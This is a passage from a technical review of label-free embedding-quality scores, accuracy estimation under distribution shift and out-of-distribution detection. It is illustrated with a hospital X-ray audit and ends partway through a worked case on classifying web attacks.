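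The method needs the density to be even only as far as each point's second neighbour, so it copes well with curved surfaces. Facco and colleagues estimated 2.01 dimensions for 2,500 points from a rolled-up sheet. But the estimate depends on the sample size. For a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points and rose as they added more, because neighbours became close enough for the noise to matter. A hospital should therefore compare encoders on the same scans, with only one scan per patient because near-identical scans make the estimate too low.

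Proponents of these scores expect accurate encoders to have a high RankMe and a low intrinsic dimension. An encoder can have both, because embeddings on a curve that winds through all 768 coordinates have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high RankMe.

### A comparison of 260 vision models

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested all four scores on 260 vision models. Of these, 209 were trained with labels, 32 with self-supervision, and 19 with both. For each model and dataset, they computed the scores from the last layer's embeddings. They measured accuracy with a linear probe, trained with labels, and a nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image. They ranked the models by score and by accuracy, and correlated the two rankings. Because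 many models were closely related, they grouped similar ones when testing for significance.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the correlation with the linear probe's accuracy and the second is the correlation with the nearest-neighbour probe's. The last column covers only the linear probe. Italics mark correlations that were not statistically significant.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | Self-Cluster | Decay exponent |
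|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, everyday objects | −0.60 / −0.55 | 0.24 / 0.34 | *−0.18* / −0.53 | *−0.02* |
| ImageNet, everyday objects | −0.63 / −0.67 | 0.22 / 0.37 | *−0.09* / −0.44 | *−0.12* |
| Food-101, dishes | −0.37 / −0.37 | 0.38 / 0.47 | −0.30 / −0.58 | *−0.03* |
| Flowers-102, flower varieties | −0.76 / −0.69 | *0.09* / 0.31 | −0.26 / −0.55 | 0.32 |
| Places-365, scenes | −0.18 / −0.21 | 0.46 / 0.54 | −0.27 / −0.60 | *−0.18* |
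| EuroSAT, satellite images | −0.21 / −0.25 | 0.42 / 0.56 | *0.09* / −0.36 | 0.30 |

Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent predictor, and encoders with lower values tended to be more accurate on every dataset. If score and accuracy are jointly normal, a correlation of −0.76 means that the encoder with the lower dimension would be more accurate in about 78% of pairs of encoders. That share would be 71% at −0.60 and only 56% at −0.18, compared with 50% by chance.

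Larger models might have both lower dimensions and higher accuracy, so Arputharaj and colleagues controlled for the number of weights. The correlation weakened from −0.60 to −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and from −0.76 to −0.66 on Flowers-102, and it disappeared on Places-365 (−0.02).

The decay exponent was unreliable partly because its value depends on which part of the spectrum the line is fitted to. On Flowers-102, changing the fitting range changed the correlation from 0.32 to −0.29, and both were statistically significant.

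Replacing the linear probe with the nearest-neighbour probe hardly changed how well intrinsic dimension predicted accuracy, but it made Self-Cluster a much better predictor. This makes sense because Self-Cluster and the nearest-neighbour probe both depend on cosine similarities. The condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, became a worse predictor, and its correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that the earlier correlation mostly reflected the numerical method they used to fit the linear probe. A score that predicts accuracy with one probe may therefore not predict it with another, even on the same embeddings.

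### Results by architecture and training method

RankMe correlated with accuracy far more strongly within a single architecture than across all the models in the table. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with linear-probe accuracy was 0.82 for ConvNeXT models, 0.90 for RegNet, 0.84 for ResNet and 0.60 for vision transformers, compared with 0.24 for all models together. The correlation was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of architecture and dataset.

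Much of this success may come from the number of coordinates in the embeddings, which a hospital could check without computing any score. RankMe cannot exceed that number, and larger models in a family often have both more coordinates and higher accuracy. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations was significantly positive, and several were strongly negative.

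Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with accuracy in 16 of the 24 combinations. On Flowers-102, the correlation was −0.95 for ConvNeXT models and −0.91 for vision transformers. For ResNets, the correlation was significant only on ImageNet and Flowers-102, and it was −0.06 on CIFAR-100.

The next table separates self-supervised models from those trained with labels, again using the linear probe, with italics for correlations that were not significant.

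| Dataset | Self-Cluster, self-supervised | Self-Cluster, with labels | Intrinsic dimension, self-supervised | Intrinsic dimension, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | *−0.03* | −0.69 | −0.56 |
| ImageNet | −0.73 | *−0.11* | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Food-101 | −0.91 | *−0.12* | −0.73 | *−0.23* |
| Flowers-102 | −0.89 | *−0.02* | −0.88 | −0.66 |
| Places-365 | −0.63 | *−0.15* | −0.52 | *−0.11* |
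| EuroSAT | *−0.25* | *0.09* | *0.28* | *−0.19* |

Self-Cluster strongly predicted accuracy for self-supervised models on five datasets but was useless for models trained with labels. Many self-supervised methods, unlike training with labels, are designed to spread embeddings out to prevent collapse, so the score may measure how well that worked.

RAD-DINO is self-supervised, so these results give our hospital some reason to compare it with similar encoders using Self-Cluster and intrinsic dimension, but they may not apply to chest X-rays. The study included only 32 self-supervised models and no medical images. Neither score worked for those models on satellite images, which were the least like everyday photographs, and chest X-rays are also very different from everyday photographs.

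A score that predicts accuracy for one collection of models may not predict it for another. In an earlier test by Tsitsulin and colleagues, many scores predicted ImageNet accuracy well across about 30 selected models, but most of the correlations fell to nearly zero when the test used more than 1,000 models and a smaller set of images. Self-Cluster, which they computed only for the larger collection, was one of the few scores with a significant correlation there. However, Arputharaj and colleagues found no significant relationship between Self-Cluster and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

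### Choosing a layer in text encoders

Label-free scores can also help choose a layer within one encoder. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on text encoders in 383 combinations of model, task and settings. Always choosing the best layer, which requires labels, would have improved results by an average of 3.00 percentage points over the last layer. Choosing by RankMe gained 0.45 points, and choosing by intrinsic dimension lost 0.90.

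Their own Stable Geometry Index gained 1.20 points. It adds up several properties of each layer, including effective rank, how poorly a power law fits the spectrum, and intrinsic dimension. A higher intrinsic dimension raises the index, although a lower one went with higher accuracy in the comparison of vision models. One study was about layers and the other about whole encoders, but the reversal shows that a lower intrinsic dimension is not always better.

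The index uses no labels when it runs, but it favours layers about four-fifths of the way through the encoder, a preference Batra and colleagues took from earlier studies that used labelled probes. Without this preference, the gain falls to 0.73 points. Across all the model families they tested, the index gained 3.18 points on classification but only 0.06 on multiple-choice questions.

Two newer scores, which Arputharaj and colleagues did not test, use other kinds of evidence. *FLARE* (2026) rates a text encoder by how well its embeddings predict those of other encoders, which could favour an encoder that shares the others' nuisance factors. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) links points that lie within a set distance of each other and measures how connected groups and loops appear and disappear as that distance grows. The paper reports that its score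 performs better than RankMe on financial, user-behaviour and recommendation data.

### Does good OOD detection indicate good embeddings?

Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* that an encoder can separate unfamiliar inputs well without having learned good embeddings in general. They trained SimCLR, the self-supervised method described earlier, on small photographs of one kind of object and tested whether it could recognise nine other kinds as unfamiliar. They repeated this for four kinds of object and followed the encoders through thousands of passes over the training data.

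OOD detection peaked within a few hundred training passes and then got much worse, while the accuracy of a linear probe barely changed. The embeddings had gradually spread more evenly over all directions, so unfamiliar images were more likely to land near familiar ones, but the classes remained linearly separable. With SimSiam, a method that does not push different images apart, the embeddings spread out more slowly and detection stayed close to its peak.

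Yousef and colleagues then changed SimCLR to scale its embeddings to unit length during training. After 5,000 passes, this version was much better at OOD detection than the original, although their linear-probe accuracy was almost the same. The improvement therefore came from how the embeddings were distributed, not from how much class information they contained.

This was a small experiment with an unusual training set, but Janiak and colleagues' later comparison of large encoders also found that classification accuracy is a poor guide to OOD detection. A hospital that needs both accurate diagnoses and reliable OOD detection should therefore test them separately. In Arputharaj and colleagues' self-supervised models, evenly spread embeddings went with higher accuracy, but embeddings of this kind harmed detection in SimCLR.

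### The same embeddings with different accuracy

Even a much better score could not predict accuracy in every case. Suppose the hospital's model reads 1,000 new scans, 100 of them from a new ward. It classifies all 100 of those as healthy and is right on 810 of the other 900. Its accuracy is 91% if the new ward's patients are healthy, but 81% if they all have a new kind of pneumonia that the model misses.

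The scans, embeddings and predictions are identical in both cases, and so are RankMe, Self-Cluster, the intrinsic dimension, the silhouettes, the distances to the reference set and the model's confidence. Any method that uses only these must give the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least five percentage points in at least one case. Collecting more unlabelled scans from the ward would not help. The true labels can also change when the scans do not, for instance if doctors adopt a stricter definition of an enlarged heart.

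*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Even someone who knows the old inputs and labels perfectly, and the exact distribution of the new inputs, cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data without further assumptions that fix how the new labels depend on the inputs.

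Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar result for models that return a list of plausible diagnoses. The list has to include the correct diagnosis in, say, 90% of the cases of each disease. They change the labels in one region to construct two situations that look the same without new labels but require different lists. A method that meets the requirement in both situations must return unnecessarily long lists in one of them.

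Ranking encoders has the same problem. Suppose one encoder is better for detecting pneumonia and another for rib fractures. RankMe gives each encoder a single value on the same scans, so its ranking is the same for both tasks and must be wrong for one. The correlations for the 260 models are consistent with this. Intrinsic dimension worked best there when the labels named kinds of object or flower, and a score can do well on such tasks but fail when the labels describe something else.

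### Assumptions that make accuracy predictable

The hospital can estimate the model's accuracy if it can assume that some relationship between scans and labels has stayed the same. Suppose that last year 10% of patients had pneumonia, and the model flagged 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It therefore flagged 12.5% of all scans, and its accuracy was 93.5%. This month it flags 27.5% of scans.

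Under **covariate shift**, the mix of scans changes, but a given scan is as likely as before to show pneumonia. The new scans must also resemble some of the old ones. If we treat the flag as the only relevant feature of a scan, 64% of flagged scans still show pneumonia and 97.7% of the others do not, which gives an estimated accuracy of 88.4%.

Under **label shift**, pneumonia becomes more or less common, but scans with pneumonia look the same as before, and so do scans without it. The model therefore still flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of the rest. Flagging 27.5% of all patients means that 30% now have pneumonia, and the estimated accuracy is 90.5%. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends this calculation to many classes. The calculation fails if the model cannot tell some of the classes apart.

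The same flags therefore lead to different estimates under different assumptions, and Garg and colleagues show that unlabelled data may not be enough to determine which assumption is right. The hospital needs other information, such as whether there is a flu outbreak or a new scanner.

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence, estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. If the model was right on 90% of labelled old scans, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those scans exceeded. If only 82% of the new scans exceed that level, it predicts 82% accuracy. Across many image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier methods' estimates. It still needs labels for the old scans, and it would give the same estimate whether the patients in the new ward were healthy or ill.

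### What a small labelled sample costs

The hospital can estimate the model's accuracy without these assumptions by labeling a random sample of this month's scans, as long as the labels are correct. If the model is right on 90 of 100 scans, its true accuracy is plausibly between 83% and 94%. If it is right on 360 of 400, the range narrows to 87% to 93%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many labels.

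In the example with the new ward, 200 randomly chosen scans would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 91% from 81% at least 95% of the time. Labelling them at two minutes each would take less than seven hours.

The hospital can also use labels to compare two encoders efficiently, by testing both on the same scans and looking only at those where their probes disagree. Suppose the probes disagree on 40 of 300 test scans, and the first is right on 28 of these. If the encoders were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The hospital also needs labelled scans to train the probes, but it can use the same scans for training and testing by repeatedly training on four-fifths of them and testing on the rest.

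Rare diseases take more labelling to check, because a random sample contains few cases. For the lists of plausible diagnoses, Han and colleagues calculate how many labelled cases of each disease a hospital needs before their method can rule that disease out for any scan. With ten diagnoses, a target of 90% for each and 95% confidence overall, the hospital needs at least 57 cases per diagnosis. If a disease appears in 1% of scans, the hospital would have to label about 5,700 randomly chosen scans to find that many.

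## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

The hospital can use a labelled sample to estimate how often its model is wrong, but not to find which of the other scans it gets wrong. Staff could ask a radiologist to check the scans with the highest unfamiliarity scores, assuming that the model makes most of its mistakes on those scans because it learned from familiar ones. The evidence for this assumption is mixed, and it is easy to misread because studies use "reliability" to mean different things.

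### Unfamiliarity, errors and accuracy under a shift

A model can misclassify a familiar scan and correctly classify an unfamiliar one. Suppose an adult has early pneumonia that shows only as a faint shadow behind the heart. The scan comes from the usual machine and its embedding lies among thousands of healthy ones, so the detector accepts it and the model classifies it as healthy. The embedding of a child's X-ray may lie far from a reference set of adults, yet the X-ray may show pneumonia so plainly that the model classifies it correctly.

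| Task | What it concerns | What scoring requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | One input | The input's source |
| Predicting errors | One input and one model's prediction for it | The correct label |
| Staying accurate under a shift | One model and a whole set of new inputs | Correct labels for a sample of the set |

A detector can be good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but poor at predicting which ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a new scanner produces slightly sharper images. The detector correctly flags 950 of the first 1,000 scans as unfamiliar, but the model is right on 930 of the 1,000, the same rate as before. The flags are almost useless for predicting errors, because the model is right on at least 880 of the 950 flagged scans.

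Detecting unfamiliar inputs also detects errors when the inputs belong to a category the model has no label for. A model that must choose between "pneumonia" and "heart failure" will be wrong about every patient who has only a collapsed lung. But a probe that predicts whether the heart is enlarged may still be right about those patients.

### Measuring error prediction

To test whether a score predicts errors, the auditor sorts labelled scans from most to least familiar, accepts only those above a cut-off, and calculates the error rate among them. Repeating this for every cut-off gives a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of scans accepted.

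Suppose the model misclassifies 20 of 100 scans. The table gives the number of errors and the error rate among the accepted scans for two scores and for a perfect one.

| Scans accepted | Score A | Score B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 (4%) | 6 (24%) | 0 (0%) |
| 50 | 4 (8%) | 11 (22%) | 0 (0%) |
| 75 | 9 (12%) | 15 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 100 | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) | 20 (20%) |

The 25 least familiar scans by score A include 11 of the model's errors. If a radiologist reads those scans, the model's error rate on the rest falls to 12%. The 25 least familiar scans by score B include only five errors, as many as 25 random scans would on average.

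The area under the curve is the average error rate over all cut-offs, so lower is better. Over the four cut-offs in the table, it is 11% for score A, 21.5% for score B and 5% for the perfect score. The area also depends on the model's overall error rate, so it is a poor way to compare scores from different models. A newer version, AUGRC, divides the number of errors among accepted scans by the total number of scans. Score A's four errors among 50 accepted scans then count as 4% instead of 8%.

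Researchers also use AUROC for error prediction, to measure how well a score separates misclassified inputs from correctly classified ones rather than unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The two measurements are easy to confuse because they look alike in a table of results.

### Filtering predictions by embedding density

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (Kazanskii and Kasianov, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that distance can predict errors. It tests six classifiers trained on ImageNet, using separate encoders to embed the training images and new test images. It accepts a classifier's prediction only if at least *N* training images lie within a distance *L* of the test image.

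One test set was ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs in the same categories as ImageNet. DeiT-Base, a transformer classifier, classified 69.6% of these images correctly. Filtering with embeddings from a DINOv2 encoder closed about 45% of the gap to 100%, averaged over acceptance rates from 10% to 100%. That works out to an average accuracy of about 83% on the accepted images.

The other test set, ObjectNet, differs much more from ImageNet. DeiT-Base was right on only 26.9% of its images. Filtering closed 21% of the gap, raising average accuracy to about 43% on the predictions it accepted. That is an improvement of roughly 16 percentage points, compared with 14 on the first test set, although Kazanskii and Kasianov describe the ObjectNet improvement as smaller. It varied a lot between groups of categories.

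They also tested whether density could distinguish the new images from ImageNet's own. The AUROC was 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, not much better than guessing, and 0.85 on ObjectNet. Nevertheless, density was useful for predicting errors on ImageNet-V2 but could not make the classifier trustworthy on ObjectNet.

Kazanskii and Kasianov chose *N* and *L* using ImageNet-V2 images for which they knew whether the prediction was right, although the method needs no labels once it is running. The results also depend on the encoder. With MobileNet-V2 embeddings, filtering closed only 19% of the gap on ImageNet-V2, and combining several encoders did worse than the best one alone.

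The encoder and the classifier can be different models, so our hospital could use RAD-DINO to filter a commercial product's predictions without access to that product's embeddings. Kazanskii and Kasianov compared density with scores based on the classifier's own output, but only on how well each score distinguished the datasets. They did not show that density predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does.

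### Is the classifier's own confidence better?

For errors on familiar images, it usually is. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained differently on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of three of these scores, which show how much performance can differ between the tasks. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label, and a low value counts as suspicious. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance described earlier. GRAM uses statistics from many layers of the network.

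| Score | Misclassified against correctly classified familiar images | Unfamiliar against correctly classified familiar images | Unfamiliar against misclassified familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but predicts errors no better than chance. MSP is good at predicting errors, but it often confuses misclassified familiar images with unfamiliar ones. This confusion does little harm if a hospital only wants to withhold doubtful predictions, since a radiologist should see both kinds of scan. It matters more if the hospital uses MSP to detect a faulty scanner.

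Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used the area under the risk–coverage curve to compare 22 scores on classifiers trained on four sets of small photographs. Scores based on the classifier's probabilities, including MSP, were best at predicting errors on familiar images for both a convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer.

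Different scores did best once unfamiliar images were included. On the convolutional network, scores that use the classifier's raw outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, did best when the new images were close to the familiar ones. For more distant images, scores based on the embedding's position relative to the class means or the boundaries between classes became more competitive. On the transformer, most of the leading scores for unfamiliar images measured how much of an embedding is lost when it is reduced to the main directions of the familiar data.

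Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these changes to how tightly each class's embeddings gather around their mean. They trained a model to use such measurements to choose a shortlist of scores, and it worked well when transferred from one convolutional network to another. But on fine-tuned transformers and ImageNet models it did about as well as a random shortlist of the same size, and it failed for the most distant images when the classifier was a probe on a self-supervised encoder. The method also needs class labels. Our hospital uses a self-supervised encoder and has few labels, so it could not rely on this method to choose a score.

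They also cite a study of medical images in which no score beat MSP across all the sources of failure it covered. The hospital could reasonably start by using its probe's own probability to predict errors, with a distance score as a separate alarm for unfamiliar scans.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) suggests a similar combination for recordings of the brain's electrical activity. MSP separated altered recordings from unaltered ones poorly, but it still predicted how well the classifier would do, except at very high confidence. A score from a generative model detected the altered recordings much better, and the classifier did little better than chance on those recordings.

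### Agreement between encoders

A hospital that has not yet trained a probe has no class probabilities to use. Park, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models*, tried to predict which inputs any later classifier would tend to get wrong. They call an input's embedding reliable if classifiers built on it for many tasks tend to be right about that input. Estimating reliability is therefore a way to predict error averaged over tasks, and an unfamiliar input can still have a reliable embedding.

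Equally good encoders can use different coordinates, so Park and colleagues compare an image's neighbours across encoders instead of its vectors. They trained ten encoders from different random starting points, found each test image's 100 nearest neighbours among 5,000 reference images in every encoder, and averaged the Jaccard overlap between the lists.

This might help because a photograph of a fox could lie beside a dog in one encoder and beside a cat in another. Its nearest neighbour is close in both, so a distance score would not flag it, but the neighbour lists differ. Park and colleagues also prove that if one reference image stays close to the test image in every encoder, and classifiers built on the different encoders agree about that reference image, the classifiers cannot disagree much about the test image. The classifiers could still all be wrong, for instance if every encoder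 misses the same small lesion.

They measured success with Kendall's *τ*, the share of image pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. When classifiers were tested on the kind of images the encoders had learned from, *τ* between neighbour agreement and accuracy (measured by the Brier score, which also takes confidence into account) was 0.17 to 0.37. If there are no ties, that means 59% to 68% of pairs were in the right order. For distance to the nearest neighbour, *τ* ranged from −0.16 to 0.34, so with some encoders, images closer to the reference set tended to have worse predictions.

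Neighbour agreement was weaker on new datasets, at 0.01 to 0.16, and the length of the embedding vector sometimes did better. Agreement was more useful for choosing which of three training methods would work best for a given image, with a *τ* of 0.31 to 0.51. Nearest-neighbour distance was worse than chance at choosing the method, probably because distances are not comparable between differently trained encoders.

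The score needs no labels, but it requires at least two encoders, and Park and colleagues trained theirs specially. The correlations are modest, so our hospital would probably get more from labelling a few hundred scans and training a probe.

### Information that distance cannot use

Distance scores can fail even when the embeddings contain the necessary information. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) audited 13 versions of a skin lesion classifier. The familiar images came from ISIC, a collection of photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin), and the unfamiliar ones from PAD-UFES, a collection of smartphone photographs.

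The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.40 for telling the two collections apart, so the smartphone photographs tended to look more typical than the dermatoscope ones. Cosine distance, nearest neighbours and the other scores did no better than about 0.45 on average. Classifiers trained on the same embeddings, with the source of each image as the label, separated the collections with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. Reversing the Mahalanobis score would have raised its AUROC only to 0.60, so its direction explains only part of its poor performance.

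Tran also varied a training penalty that pushes information about lesions and about image source into separate parts of the network. The geometry of the embeddings changed greatly, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest within-class variance rose from about 76 to 5,330, but the AUROC for detection hardly changed.

Tran calls the scores "reliability" estimates but tested only whether they distinguished the image sources, not whether they predicted misdiagnosed lesions. Training had also deliberately made the two collections hard to distinguish, so that the classifier would work on both. Distance scores from an ordinary ResNet-50 without this training had an average AUROC of 0.83, though that model also differed in size and design. The result therefore matters mainly to hospitals that train an encoder to ignore a nuisance factor such as the scanner, because a distance score may no longer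 detect a change in that factor.

In other cases the information seems mostly absent. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, tested label-free detectors in 264 settings. Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Probes trained to recognise the unfamiliar materials averaged only 0.54, so a better distance formula would probably not have helped much.

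### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures are built into the approach. In their example, a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs receives a picture of an airplane. Its training gave it no reason to learn what separates animals from machines. Suppose it learned to look only for pointed ears. If the airplane's tail resembles one, the picture's embedding lands among the cats and the classifier confidently calls it a cat.

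A distance score measures how far an embedding is from the training embeddings, and a confidence score measures how strongly the classifier favors one label over the others. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution.

One test used a network that was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and was 95% accurate. Its embeddings of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Confidence scores have another weakness, because a classifier can also be unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains several objects. Such photographs were hard to tell from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

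Even when the embeddings contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images, detecting it depends on which directions in the embeddings are used. Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful directions, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so an auditor who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose the directions in advance.

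They extend the objection to methods that model the familiar data without labels. Suppose each scan is described by a single number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for familiar scans, and mean 2 and the same standard deviation for unfamiliar ones. Scoring scans by their distance from 0, the true mean of the familiar scans, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Scoring them by their distance from −100 gives 0.92, even though −100 describes the familiar scans very badly, because only high values then count as suspicious. If the unfamiliar scans had a mean of −2 instead, distance from −100 would give 0.08. The best score therefore depends on the unfamiliar scans as well as the familiar ones.

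The argument about cats and dogs applies less strongly to an encoder such as RAD-DINO, which was not trained on a short list of labels, so its training put less pressure on it to discard other information. But Li and colleagues also tested the largest version of DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder. On a difficult set of photographs, a linear classifier trained on both the familiar and the unfamiliar embeddings still fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC. Practical detectors did worse than that classifier, so the problem of choosing directions remains.

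A non-linear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the linear classifier's shortfall irreducible. In the skin-lesion audit, a random forest distinguished the image sources with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the linear probes.

There seems to be no direct published reply to the argument, but some results count against concluding from it that all detectors fail. The nearest-neighbour score that Krumpl and colleagues tested had an overall AUROC of 0.88, even though all 56 of their networks were ImageNet classifiers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take failures as a sign that the score does not suit the embeddings, and expect a better match to help. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many categories generally improves detection. Their argument shows that detection cannot be guaranteed,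 but not how well it works on a particular hospital's scans.

They also point out that better detection can reduce accuracy under a shift. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most new categories but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Accuracy under a shift therefore needs its own test after any change to a model. For example, Gniewkowski's URL classifier, discussed later, transferred worse after its repair.

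### When a strange input gets a familiar embedding

The argument about wrong questions leaves room for better detectors, but there is also a limit that no detector can overcome. Let *f* be the encoder and *s* any score computed from embeddings. If a strange input *x* and a familiar input *x*′ have the same embedding, then

*s*(*f*(*x*)) = *s*(*f*(*x*′))

The detector must treat both inputs alike, whatever formula it uses and however many reference scans it has.

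The same limit applies when the embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar scans only partly overlap. Suppose 30% of unfamiliar scans have embeddings distributed exactly like those of familiar scans, and the threshold flags 5% of familiar scans. The detector will flag, on average, only 5% of that 30%. Even if it flags all the remaining unfamiliar scans, it will catch an average of only 71.5% of unfamiliar scans.

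An encoder that responds too weakly to a change causes a similar problem. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) gives a formal condition for this in models that predict the result of a robot's action. Suppose changing the action by one unit moves the true result by at least 5 units but the predicted result by at most 1. A 2-unit change in the action then moves the true result by at least 10 units and the predicted one by at most 2. If the prediction was exact before the change, it is now wrong by at least 8 units, but a detector that allows the prediction to move by up to 2 units will accept it.

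To catch such inputs, the hospital has to look outside the embedding. It can check the image file for an unexpected size, scanner model or brightness, or use an earlier layer or another encoder that may have kept the difference. Muthyala and colleagues' retrained network found small marks in X-rays that probes on RAD-DINO could not detect. However, a hospital often will not know which marks to look for, as Muthyala and colleagues did.

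Giving the same embedding to two scans that differ only in brightness helps the model stay accurate when the hospital changes scanners, but if the scans differ by a small tumour, the model will miss it. The detector gives no warning in either case, so only someone who looks at the scans can tell which has happened.

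## From audit findings to repairs, with a complete worked case

Gniewkowski applied the full audit–measure–improve cycle to web traffic, where the task is to tell attacks from normal requests. Fine-tuning greatly improved his embeddings by some measures and hardly at all by others, so the case also shows why the choice of measure matters when judging a repair.

### Four collections of web traffic

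Two of his four datasets contain web requests. CSIC2010 consists of automatically generated requests to one Spanish online shop, and he took the web traffic from UNSW-NB15, a network-intrusion dataset. The other two, MALICIOUSURL and ISCXURL2016, contain only web addresses (URLs).

For each dataset, Gniewkowski trained a RoBERTa encoder, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden tokens. He then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to recognise attacks from the frozen embeddings. For comparison, he trained another forest on a bag of words, which counts only how often each token occurs.

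| Dataset | F1, bag of words | F1, RoBERTa | F1, five tokens | ARI, RoBERTa | AMI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIC2010 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.118 | 0.068 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.590 | 0.471 |
| MALICIOUSURL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.340 | 0.385 |
| ISCXURL2016 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.158 | 0.171 |

Judged by F1 alone, there was little left to improve, and the much simpler bag of words did about as well as RoBERTa.

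### The token audit

Gniewkowski began the audit with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token pushes a prediction towards "attack" or "normal". For the bag of words on CSIC2010, the five most influential features were the number of tokens unseen in training, the percent sign, the slash, a marker that opens the text, and "modo", a parameter name used by the shop. The percent sign makes sense because attackers often use it to encode characters, but "modo" would be meaningless on another website.

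He then trained a single decision tree on the five most influential tokens of each dataset. Its F1 was at least 0.92 on three of the four datasets, so a classifier can score well on those three without learning much about attacks. But to catch 99% of the attacks in CSIC2010, the tree had to flag 77% of normal requests, compared with 3% for the classifier using RoBERTa.

The RoBERTa embeddings looked more sensible. Gniewkowski picked an SQL injection, an attack that tries to make a website's database run a command, and looked up its 200 nearest neighbours. The ones he lists, from the nearest to the 200th, are all injection attempts. SHAP gave weight to database commands such as DROP, but it gave more to "cache", which has no obvious connection with attacks.

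### What clustering and OOD detection added

Gniewkowski next ran k-means on the RoBERTa embeddings with 2 to 10 clusters and reported the best score for each dataset. On ISCXURL2016, the classifier's F1 was 0.998 but the ARI was only 0.158. He treats this combination as an early warning of shortcuts, although weak clusters could have several other causes.

For CSIC2010, the labels are a likely explanation. According to CSIC, the Spanish research council that built the dataset, its "anomalous" requests include SQL injections, requests for obsolete files, and harmless mistakes such as a telephone number made of letters. These have little in common except that they are not normal, and ARI penalises a clustering that separates them. This may also be why the neighbours of one attack looked so good, since an encoder can put similar attacks next to each other without putting all attacks in one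 place.

To test OOD detection, Gniewkowski treated one dataset as familiar and the others as unfamiliar, and added random background data as a far-OOD set. He scored inputs by nearest-neighbour distance and by the global Mahalanobis score. Detection was almost perfect when CSIC2010 or UNSW-NB15 was the familiar dataset, and every AUROC was at least 0.948 with ISCXURL2016. MALICIOUSURL was much harder even though its ARI was twice that of ISCXURL2016, so poor clusters and poor OOD detection are separate problems.

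With MALICIOUSURL as the familiar data and CSIC2010 as the unfamiliar data, the neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.857 and an FPR95 of 1.000. As in the earlier example, the AUROC was good but the threshold was useless, because the detector accepted every unfamiliar request. The CSIC2010 requests all went to one shop, so their distances were probably similar, and a small change in the threshold could make the detector catch all of them instead of none.

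The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.205 on the same pair, far below chance. This can happen when familiar data form several groups around an empty centre.

### Fine-tuning with an anchor

To repair the embeddings, Gniewkowski fine-tuned each encoder on pairs of requests, about half of them from the same class. He scaled the embeddings to unit length, so that the distance *d* between two requests lies between 0 and 2, and used a contrastive loss:

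- for two requests of the same class, loss = ½ *d*²
- for two requests of different classes, loss = ½ max(0, 0.5 − *d*)²

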